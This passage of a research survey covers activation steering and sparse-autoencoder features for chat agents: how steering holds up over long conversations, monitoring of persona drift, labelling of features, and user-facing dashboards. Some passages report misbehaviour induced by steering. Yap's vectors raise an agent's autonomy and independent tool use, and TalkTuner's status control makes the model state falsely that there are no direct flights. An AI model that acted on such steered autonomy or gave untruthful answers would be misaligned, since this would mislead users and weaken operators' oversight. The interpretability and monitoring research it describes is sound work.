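The researchers had trained the original adapter only on single replies. They then trained a second version with one to four earlier, unrelated turns placed before half of the requests. The second version's overall score, which also covers fluency and answering the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original's was 0.75 at turn ten. Training the second version took 12 GPU-hours instead of about 4.

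Repeating the prompt in every user message worked nearly as well. It scored 1.34 overall at turn ten, compared with 0.25 for a prompt given once, and adding the original adapter raised the score to 1.47. The shop could insert "reply warmly" before each customer message without training anything, so a steering method should have to beat the repeated prompt as well as the single one.

This test puts a prompt given only once at a disadvantage. The requests in AxBench are unrelated, and the instruction appeared in the first user message, not in a system prompt, so a model could reasonably assume that it applied only to the first request.

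### Roles over 30 turns

The longest test found no clear advantage for steering. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) studied six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. They had the model answer the same 90 questions with a prompt that assigned a role and with its default prompt, and took the difference in activations as a dense direction for that role.

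They then ran 18 conversations of 30 turns under each condition. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B, turns 1–5 | Qwen2.5-7B, turns 26–30 | Llama 3.1 8B, turns 1–5 | Llama 3.1 8B, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Role vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Both | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

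On Qwen, the score declined a little more slowly with the vector than with the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Using both gave the highest starting score but the fastest decline, and ended about level with the prompt alone. On Llama, the score declined significantly more slowly with the vector (p = 0.049), but it had less room to fall, since only 11.1% of first replies fully succeeded with the vector, compared with 44.4% with the prompt.

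In the last five turns on Qwen, the vector's rate of full success was 13.3 percentage points higher than the prompt's. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, because they chose that window after seeing the first results. With 18 conversations per condition, the test could also have missed a modest benefit.

### Why the results differ

The tests disagree largely because the prompts' effects faded at very different rates. The prompt lost 86% of its concept score over ten turns in *DIAL*, while the role prompt on Qwen lost about 8% of its score over 30 turns, which left steering little to improve. The scales aren't equivalent, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

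How long an instruction lasts probably depends on what it asks for. Chat models easily keep up a role, and a conversation already full of a lawyer's answers encourages more of them. An instruction to mention islands goes against the context at every turn if the conversation is about something else. Warmth seems closer to a role than to a topic, so an instruction to be warm might last fairly well, though this is a guess because none of these three tests included warmth.

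The quality of the steering direction also matters. Xenos and colleagues derived both the filtered direction and the difference of means from labelled examples and applied both at every token, but one ended at 80% and the other at 10%. They also chose each method's strength to suit the first turn, and a strength that is just tolerable in one reply may be too much once the model's context contains several replies written at that strength.

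### Constant and adaptive strength

Repetition may be partly a result of pushing when no push is necessary. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a constant push with two methods that first check each token. All three use a dense direction. The adaptive methods measure how far the activation already extends along it, and do nothing if this value, ρ, is above a threshold m. If ρ is below m, one method moves it to a target value s. The other reflects it across the threshold by adding

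2α(m − ρ)

where α = 1 gives an exact mirror image. The table shows what happens to three tokens with m = 1, s = 3 and a constant push of 2.

| Before | Constant push | Moved to target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The constant push moves the first token furthest from its proper value, although that token needed no correction. The mirror method only slightly changes a token just below the threshold.

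Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. Another copy of the model played the user. The honesty test had 20 five-turn scenarios in which the user questioned an agent that was hiding several aspects of a mistake. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations in which a distressed user sought support.

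All three methods restored the desired trait and maintained it. The constant push caused the most repetition in both tests, and its replies became less coherent over the ten turns about compassion. Replies from both adaptive methods stayed coherent, and the mirror method produced the least repetition. Repetition meant reusing the same four-word sequences or writing sentences very similar to earlier ones. Because unsteered conversations also repeat more as they grow longer, Herbster and colleagues compared the methods with unsteered baselines.

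This long test is the closest to warmth in customer service, but the simulated user was distressed throughout, so compassion was always appropriate. The adaptive methods add compassion whenever the agent's activations show too little of it, whether or not the user wants any. They would still add it if a customer wrote "It's here, thanks!" and the activations showed too little.

Clamping a sparse feature falls between the two approaches, because it varies the push from token to token but also lowers values that are already high. None of these studies measured whether clamping causes less repetition than a constant push over a long conversation.

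### Does an edit sustain itself?

If one edit could put an agent into a lasting state, the shop could steer only the first reply. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested a smaller version of this idea across a model's layers. They added a dense vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the edit into a new representation, its effect should have survived the subtraction.

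The tests used short word tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish or putting verbs into the past tense. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around blocks 22–24 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18–25 in Llama 3.1 8B. The models kept depending on the added vector through most of their layers.

The vectors were also far larger than anything the models produced without steering. In the two cases that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, they were 77 and 26 times the typical difference between the activations for a prompt that demonstrated the task and one that didn't. When scaled down to that size, they had almost no effect. This fits the suspicion that steering often forces an answer without recreating the state in which the model would normally give it.

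Shih and colleagues found that an edit can last when a model has learned to track a state explicitly. They trained a Qwen model on two simple systems in which moves change a state, and had it write down the state after each move. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They then flipped the model's internal value for this bit but left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one system and 91% in the other.

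When the model wrote its own record in the second system, it continued from the edited value in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps. A shop's agent might similarly track whether it has already apologised. But these models learned to track a state that, unlike an agent's warmth, follows a fixed rule, and Shih and colleagues didn't test emotion or conversation.

An edit can persist between turns through the words already written and through the cache. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested the cache by repeating their role experiment with the stored activations from earlier steered replies. On Qwen, the average score fell from 2.39 in the first five turns to 2.27 in the last five, almost the same as with ordinary steering. On Llama, it fell from 2.18 to 1.91. The rate of decline didn't differ reliably from the rate under ordinary steering on either model (p = 0.66 and p = 0.33).

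The cached edits therefore didn't clearly make the role last longer, but the researchers steered every new reply, so they didn't test what happens when steering stops. The cache could matter more for steering applied only while the model reads the prompt. The cache might also have contributed to the repetitive loops that Xenos and colleagues saw, but they didn't repeat their test with a cleared cache, and the repetitive text alone could have kept the loops going.

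An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could steer five replies, stop, and continue the conversation in two versions, one that keeps the old cache and one that recomputes it from the same words without steering. Any difference in warmth between the two would come from the cache. If both stayed warmer than a conversation that was never steered, the words alone would be enough to keep the agent warm.

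### When the agent's character drifts

An agent can also change during a conversation when nobody is steering it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) uses dense directions for character traits such as sycophancy. A developer can monitor these directions to detect a trait before it appears in the text, or steer against the trait.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the agent's whole character. It finds a direction that separates a chat model's default assistant from other characters the model can play. According to Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' summary, training only loosely holds models near the assistant's region of activation space, and they can drift away from it. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature often cause this drift. The shop would therefore want to check for it when a customer is upset.

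Lu and colleagues' correction limits how far activations can move from the assistant's usual range. Like Herbster and colleagues' adaptive methods, it leaves the model alone while its activations stay in range. It suits a property that should stay constant, such as being a helpful assistant, better than an emotion that should change with the conversation, because a model can stay in the assistant's character and still apologise when it should congratulate.

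The boundary between a role and the assistant's general character is also unclear. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that 36–84% of the squared length of each role vector lay along a direction common to all six roles. They suggest comparing this direction with the assistant's. On Qwen, the part specific to each role raised the success rate of single replies by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the shared part and 22.8 for the whole vector. A shop that monitored only the shared direction could miss a change from one role to another.

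### Choosing sparse features for each message

Another way to handle a changing conversation is to choose which sparse features to edit for each new message. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) does this to make replies more like those that people or automated judges prefer. It uses one SAE in an early layer to read the prompt and another, usually in a late layer, to edit the reply.

The method starts with prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected reply. For prompt feature *i* and reply feature *j*, it computes

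Aᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ × (share of tokens activating *j* in the preferred reply − share in the rejected reply)

where gᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is common enough in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Suppose a "complaint" feature passes this test in two prompts out of four. In both cases, a "filler phrase" feature is active on 10% of the tokens in the preferred reply and 30% in the rejected one. The entry is (2 × −0.2) / 4 = −0.1, which suggests reducing filler when a customer complains.

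For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 features active on the largest share of the prompt's tokens and adds up their entries for each reply feature. It then weakens the 16 reply features with the lowest totals, but only on tokens where they are already active. This restriction avoids adding a feature to a sentence where it doesn't fit.

The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions that each have one follow-up, with GPT-4o as the judge.

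| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features chosen for each prompt | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| Fixed set of sparse features | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |
| Dense direction | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
| Prompt | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 |
| No steering | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |

Choosing features for each prompt improved every model, but using the fixed set made them all worse, which supports the idea that one unchanging edit suits varied requests poorly. DSPA's advantage over prompting was less consistent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of single replies, where prompting scored 22.51 on Gemma 2 9B and DSPA scored 20.00.

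Many of the features that DSPA edits concern discourse. Wedgwood and colleagues took the 50 features in Gemma 2 9B that the method ranked highest for weakening and the 50 it ranked highest for strengthening. GPT-5-mini classed 34 of the first group and 28 of the second as managing the flow of conversation, compared with 15 of 50 random features. The main experiments only weakened features. Of the five strongest candidates for weakening, one was labeled as polite opening phrases and another as filler that smooths conversation. A shop that wanted a warmer agent might prefer to keep both.

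These labels are approximate, and no one systematically checked them against human judgment. The results also concern general preference, so they don't show that an operator could use the same features to request a particular move.

DSPA might also be slow to adapt to changes in a long conversation. It ranks features by the share of prompt tokens on which they are active. If the prompt includes the whole history, a new 50-token message after 1,950 earlier tokens makes up only 2.5% of the total. If the customer's mood had just changed from angry to relieved, features from the angry messages could still dominate the ranking. Using only the latest message would avoid this, but could lose context that the agent needs.

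Better training data for the SAE could help. Researchers often join unrelated texts and cut them into blocks of equal length before training. FAST, a 2025 method for SAEs on chat models, processes each conversation separately and in full, which is closer to what a dialogue agent reads. Wedgwood and colleagues found some evidence that conversational data matters for steering when they trained Gemma's public SAEs further on conversations between people and assistants. The extra training raised the MT-Bench score of Gemma 2 9B from 3.04 to 3.48 when they steered only by weakening features, though the judge was different from the one in the table. The extra training made no difference to the 2B model on average across three ways of steering.

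None of these long-conversation tests used sparse features to control sentiment, intent or discourse. The tests with five or more turns used dense directions or a learned adapter, and DSPA's conversations had only one follow-up. A suitable test would change the customer's mood and needs at known points over 20 turns. It would compare fixed features, features chosen for each message, a dense direction and a repeated prompt, and count how many conversations stayed appropriate throughout.

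## Whether a feature's label explains a reply

Much of the case for sparse features is that they make control explainable, since they don't clearly steer better than prompts or dense directions. Suppose a customer complains that a shop's agent was oddly gushing about a late parcel. The operator checks the settings and finds that a colleague had clamped a feature labelled "warm, sympathetic tone". How well this explains the reply depends on how accurately the label describes the feature's effect.

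It helps to separate three questions:

1. Does the label correctly describe when the feature is active?
2. Does it predict how replies change when someone changes the feature?
3. Does it help a customer, an operator or an auditor understand a particular reply?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly separates three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts the sentiment of a text, that steering with it changes the sentiment, and that it plays a part in the model's own decision about sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, and the survey treats a feature's label as a hypothesis.

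### How features get their labels

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that uses language models to label them. In *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, an explainer model reads 20 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, ten that activate it and ten random ones, and writes a description. A scorer model then uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature (detection) and which tokens within them do (fuzzing). The explainer and scorer were the same Gemini model, so they could easily misread a feature in the same way.

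A common way to score a label is

score = (correct predictions) / (all predictions)

A feature might respond to the phrase "still waiting" while the explainer labels it "angry customers". If nine of ten activating passages come from angry customers, and ten random passages are recipes and news reports, the scorer gets 19 out of 20 right and the label scores 0.95. Passages from calm customers who write "still waiting" and angry customers who use other words would test the label better. The survey describes newer methods that use such cases. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent to propose, refine and rank several descriptions.

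Tone and intent are harder to label than topics. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has its judge focus on the words where a feature is most active, and not reward a label that describes only the sentence's topic. This is a sensible way to exclude vague labels such as "important words". But a customer's anger may be spread over a whole message, so the rule could favor word-level labels for features that respond to something broader.

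A label may also fail on text unlike the examples it was based on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of features. An "angry customer" feature might therefore respond to Hindi complaints written in Devanagari script but not to the same complaints typed in Latin letters.

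All these scores concern when a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which rates how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. They found that it explains some features the other scores miss.

### Labels that fit the context but not the effect

Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature alone, at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this test is too narrow. They tested features at several strengths, alone and in groups, and compared them with random directions. They call the full set of combinations a steering grid.

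One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active in statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen adjusted this feature while asking the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each steering strength.

| Amount added | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
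| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Turning the feature down reduces disclaimers, as its label would lead one to expect, but so does turning it up. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice instead, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought", so turning the feature up is not a reliable way to make an agent more modest.

Steering also degraded much of the Qwen text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Standard checks for looping text detected no problem, so studies that rely on them may overstate how coherent their steered replies are.

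Gemma 2 2B provided a cleaner example. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down a feature labelled as representing disclaimers and comparisons with humans, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label suggests. But the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which one would not expect from the label. Nearly 89% of these replies passed the repetition test. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, partly because the text had usually degenerated by the time its style changed. The study therefore shows that a label can mislead in this way, but it does not show that this is common.

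Labels also give little information about how features work together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they suppressed all three, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations about as much, and none of 360 for five other sets of three features. None of the three labels suggests an effect on recipes. A shop that tested three "chatty" features separately could likewise miss a fault that appears only when all three are turned down.

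### Reading a trait without controlling it

The same gap appears with vectors built from many sparse features. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks. For each trait, Yap wrote prompts that called for more or less of it and trained a probe to tell them apart from the strengths of the SAE's features. The probe gives each feature a weight w, and combining the weights with the feature directions d gives a steering vector:

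v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Yap's probes on the same SAE explained 79.2% of the variance in the labels for tool use and 79.5% for risk-taking. The vector for tool use raised the number of independent actions, such as searching the web, from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario, but the vector for risk-taking produced no increase at any strength. Even in the best condition for the risk-taking vector, the agent used no tools in 70% of scenarios. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts behavior without helping to cause it.

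That conclusion may be too strong. In another of Yap's comparisons, the risk vector moderately raised the study's measure of risk-taking, the share of tool calls that run code or write files. Yap counted an agent as autonomous if it never asked the user for help, so even an agent that did nothing would count. This may be why the risk vector appeared to increase autonomy more than the autonomy vector did.

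For autonomy, Yap also tested when the steering had to happen:

| Where Yap added the vector | Independent actions per scenario |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.30 |
| Only while the model wrote | 0.32 |
| Only while it read the prompt | 1.16 |
| Both | 2.10 |

Steering had a detectable effect only when it covered the prompt, and it worked best when it covered both the prompt and the reply. Yap's explanation is that the model decides whether to ask or act while reading the prompt, then carries that decision forward in recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a running state. Many language models have no such layers, and Yap tested only one trait in one model, so the finding may not generalise. Even so, a log of feature strengths during the reply alone could fail to explain the agent's choice, because the model may have made it while reading the prompt. Steering only the reply, as Anthropic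 had earlier suggested, would also have failed in this case.

A feature may track an instruction instead of the trait it asks for. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, a developer trained a Gemma 4 model on prompts that set personality traits by number, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. The strengths of some features correlated with the number at up to about 0.9, but steering with those features had little or no reliable effect. A dense direction built from anxious and calm prompts did change the personality. Of the 32 sparse features that contributed most to that direction, none belonged to the number-tracking group, while 11 belonged to a group that distinguished anxious from calm language.

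This is not very surprising, because the neuroticism requested and the neuroticism expressed had a correlation of −0.015 across 90 replies. Information about the requested level was present but had little influence, as with the intentions that Kwon's models detected but often didn't act on. In a similar test of refusals, 13 of the 32 features overlapped, so the separation isn't universal. Still, if the shop's prompt set "warmth: 0.9" and a "warmth" feature rose to match, the feature might reflect only the setting in the prompt.

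### Whether better labels mean better steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this across 90 SAEs, which covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, based on how well a language model could predict from the labels when features would be active, and a steering score from AxBench. They then checked whether the two scores ranked the SAEs in the same order. Ignoring ties, their measure is

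τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

The result was 0.298, which means that the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. That is better than chance, but not a reliable way to choose an SAE. The link was strongest (0.54) in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and was gone in those with about 820.

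Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores more than doubled on all three models. The gains were almost uncorrelated with interpretability (τ = −0.069), and they take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant for the best steering features.

The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the study compared interpretability with the percentage gain, not with the final score. If one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first has the larger percentage gain but the second still steers better. The study also compares whole SAEs, so an operator can't learn from it whether the better-labelled of two features in the same SAE will steer better.

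### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

Suppose the shop explains apologies by logging when an "angry customer" feature is active. The log can mislead even if every message that activates the feature is angry.

One reason is feature splitting, which *DECODE* (2026) describes as a single concept spread across several features. A small dictionary might have one feature for angry customers, while a larger one might have separate features for sarcasm, threats to leave and messages in capital letters. Suppressing only the sarcasm feature would then leave most of the model's representation of anger in place.

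Feature absorption is harder to notice. *DECODE* defines it as occurring when a feature seems to represent a concept but misses some cases for no clear reason, and a different feature is active in those cases. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. For example, anger and refund demands might have perpendicular directions of length 1, with an angry refund demand as their sum. Representing it with both features at a strength of 1 adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

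If most refund demands are angry, training may therefore produce a "refund demand" feature that also represents the anger. The "angry customer" feature then stays at zero for some of the shop's angriest customers. Its label still looks right, because every message that activates it is angry. *DECODE* points out that scoring features one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. An auditor who read the log might wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't detected these customers' anger.

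Retraining the SAE could also remove the feature. Most of the top features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment disappeared when they retrained the SAE from another random start. If the shop retrained its SAE after a model update, the feature recorded last year as 4,127 might have no counterpart in the new one. Even a feature that recurs in every dictionary could have the wrong description, according to the critical survey, so recurrence alone doesn't validate a label.

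Defenders of sparse features can reply that a control can be useful without being unique or complete. If raising a feature reliably makes replies calmer and does little else, it hardly matters that another SAE would divide the same activations differently. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about early fuel gauges in cars, whose needles swung wildly as the car moved but still showed drivers whether there was any fuel.

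This is a good defence of features as controls, provided that the shop keeps the same SAE and tests each feature it uses. It is a weaker defence of features as explanations. "The agent apologised because it detected anger" implies that the agent wouldn't have apologised otherwise, and a label can't establish that. A high reading on "angry customer" is some evidence that the model registered anger, but because of absorption, a reading of zero is only weak evidence that it didn't.

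### Showing people what is inside

Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, an early dashboard for ordinary users that shows a chat model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation. Users can pin any estimate to a value they choose and regenerate the answer. The estimates come from probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B, not from sparse features.

Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes to read the attributes and another to control them. The reading probes detected the attributes slightly more accurately (94–98%, compared with 91–96% for the control probes). But steering with the control probes changed the answers as intended on 93–100% of test questions, compared with 80–93% when steering with the reading probes.

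The controls also had effects that their names didn't suggest. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said that there were no direct flights. The display would accurately show the new setting, but not that the answer had become less truthful.

In a study with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, the guesses were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even wrong guesses could help explain a reply. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classed him as female. Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the model shortened it to eight days when he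 set his status to low.

Little of this work uses sparse features. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven interfaces that let people inspect or change a model's internals. Only three are for ordinary users, and those three rely on probes or dense directions. The SAE-based tools mainly serve experts. User studies of the three interfaces are therefore only indirect evidence about whether feature labels would help a customer.

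The studies also show that people can like a display without benefiting from it. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote prompts for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a chart of personality traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, predicted from the model's activations. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. But they didn't revise their prompts more than the others did, end up with different chatbots, or feel better able to predict unintended behavior.

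They did report more trust in the chatbot, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. That result is weak because trust didn't rise significantly more in this group than in the other during the study. If the effect is real, it is a little worrying, since the chart would have increased trust without improving anything else the researchers measured.

A larger study by the same researchers had better results. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people chatted with a model for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. Some saw no chart, some saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and some saw one that changed after every message. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the model's activation scores, and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one. Both differences were modest, at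 about a third of a standard deviation. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model, but their accuracy didn't improve.

However, the study judged participants' answers against the same activation scores that the charts displayed. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, while the activation score averaged −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers treat this as the participant's error, though they also say that the replies read as supportive. They had checked that the scores followed the level of a trait requested in a system prompt, but they didn't have independent readers rate the replies in these chats. How the replies read to customers matters to a shop at least as much as the activation score.

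### What a fair explanation would include

With a steered reply, the operator knows one cause for certain, which is the edit itself. The next step is to find out how much difference it made. Suppose the operator regenerates the reply to the parcel complaint many times, and 80% of the replies are gushing with the edit but only 10% without it. If the edit never prevents gushing, then

(0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.875

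so about 88% of the gushing replies would not have been gushing without the edit. This calculation doesn't depend on the label at all. The label matters when the operator goes on to claim that the edit worked by adding warmth, and that claim needs evidence of its own.

A fair explanation of the reply would therefore include:

- the edit itself, with its strength, its layer, and whether it applied to the customer's message, the reply or both;
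- the evidence for the label, including near misses and the effects of changing the feature at several strengths;
- replies to the same message without the edit, and with a random direction of the same size;
- anything else that changed, such as facts, promises or whether the agent answered the question;
- what the account leaves out, including other relevant features and the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct.

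If nobody had steered the agent, the operator would have to remove or resample the feature and see whether the reply changed.

Huang and colleagues propose something similar for auditing AI that screens job applicants. A reviewer would pick a statement such as "limited leadership potential", trace it to parts of the résumé and to internal features, and compare two résumés that differ only in a suspected source of bias. Swapping the internal representations between the two would test whether the difference affects the assessment. The system would record the original concern, the internals examined, the interpretations, the interventions and any alternative explanations, so that someone else could review them. Nobody has yet tested this design with recruiters.

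A fluent description can't replace these tests. Some newer tools translate a model's activations into sentences, and Huang and colleagues warn that these sentences may describe things the model's computation doesn't support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism of one such tool. Huang and colleagues also caution against saying that a model "believes" or "wants", because this encourages people to see intention in statistical patterns. By the same reasoning, "apologetic wording" is a safer label than "feels sorry for the customer".

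The customer doesn't need the full record. The shop could say, "We had set our assistant to sound warmer than usual, and without that setting it would probably have just asked for your order number," if it had generated replies without the setting to support that claim.
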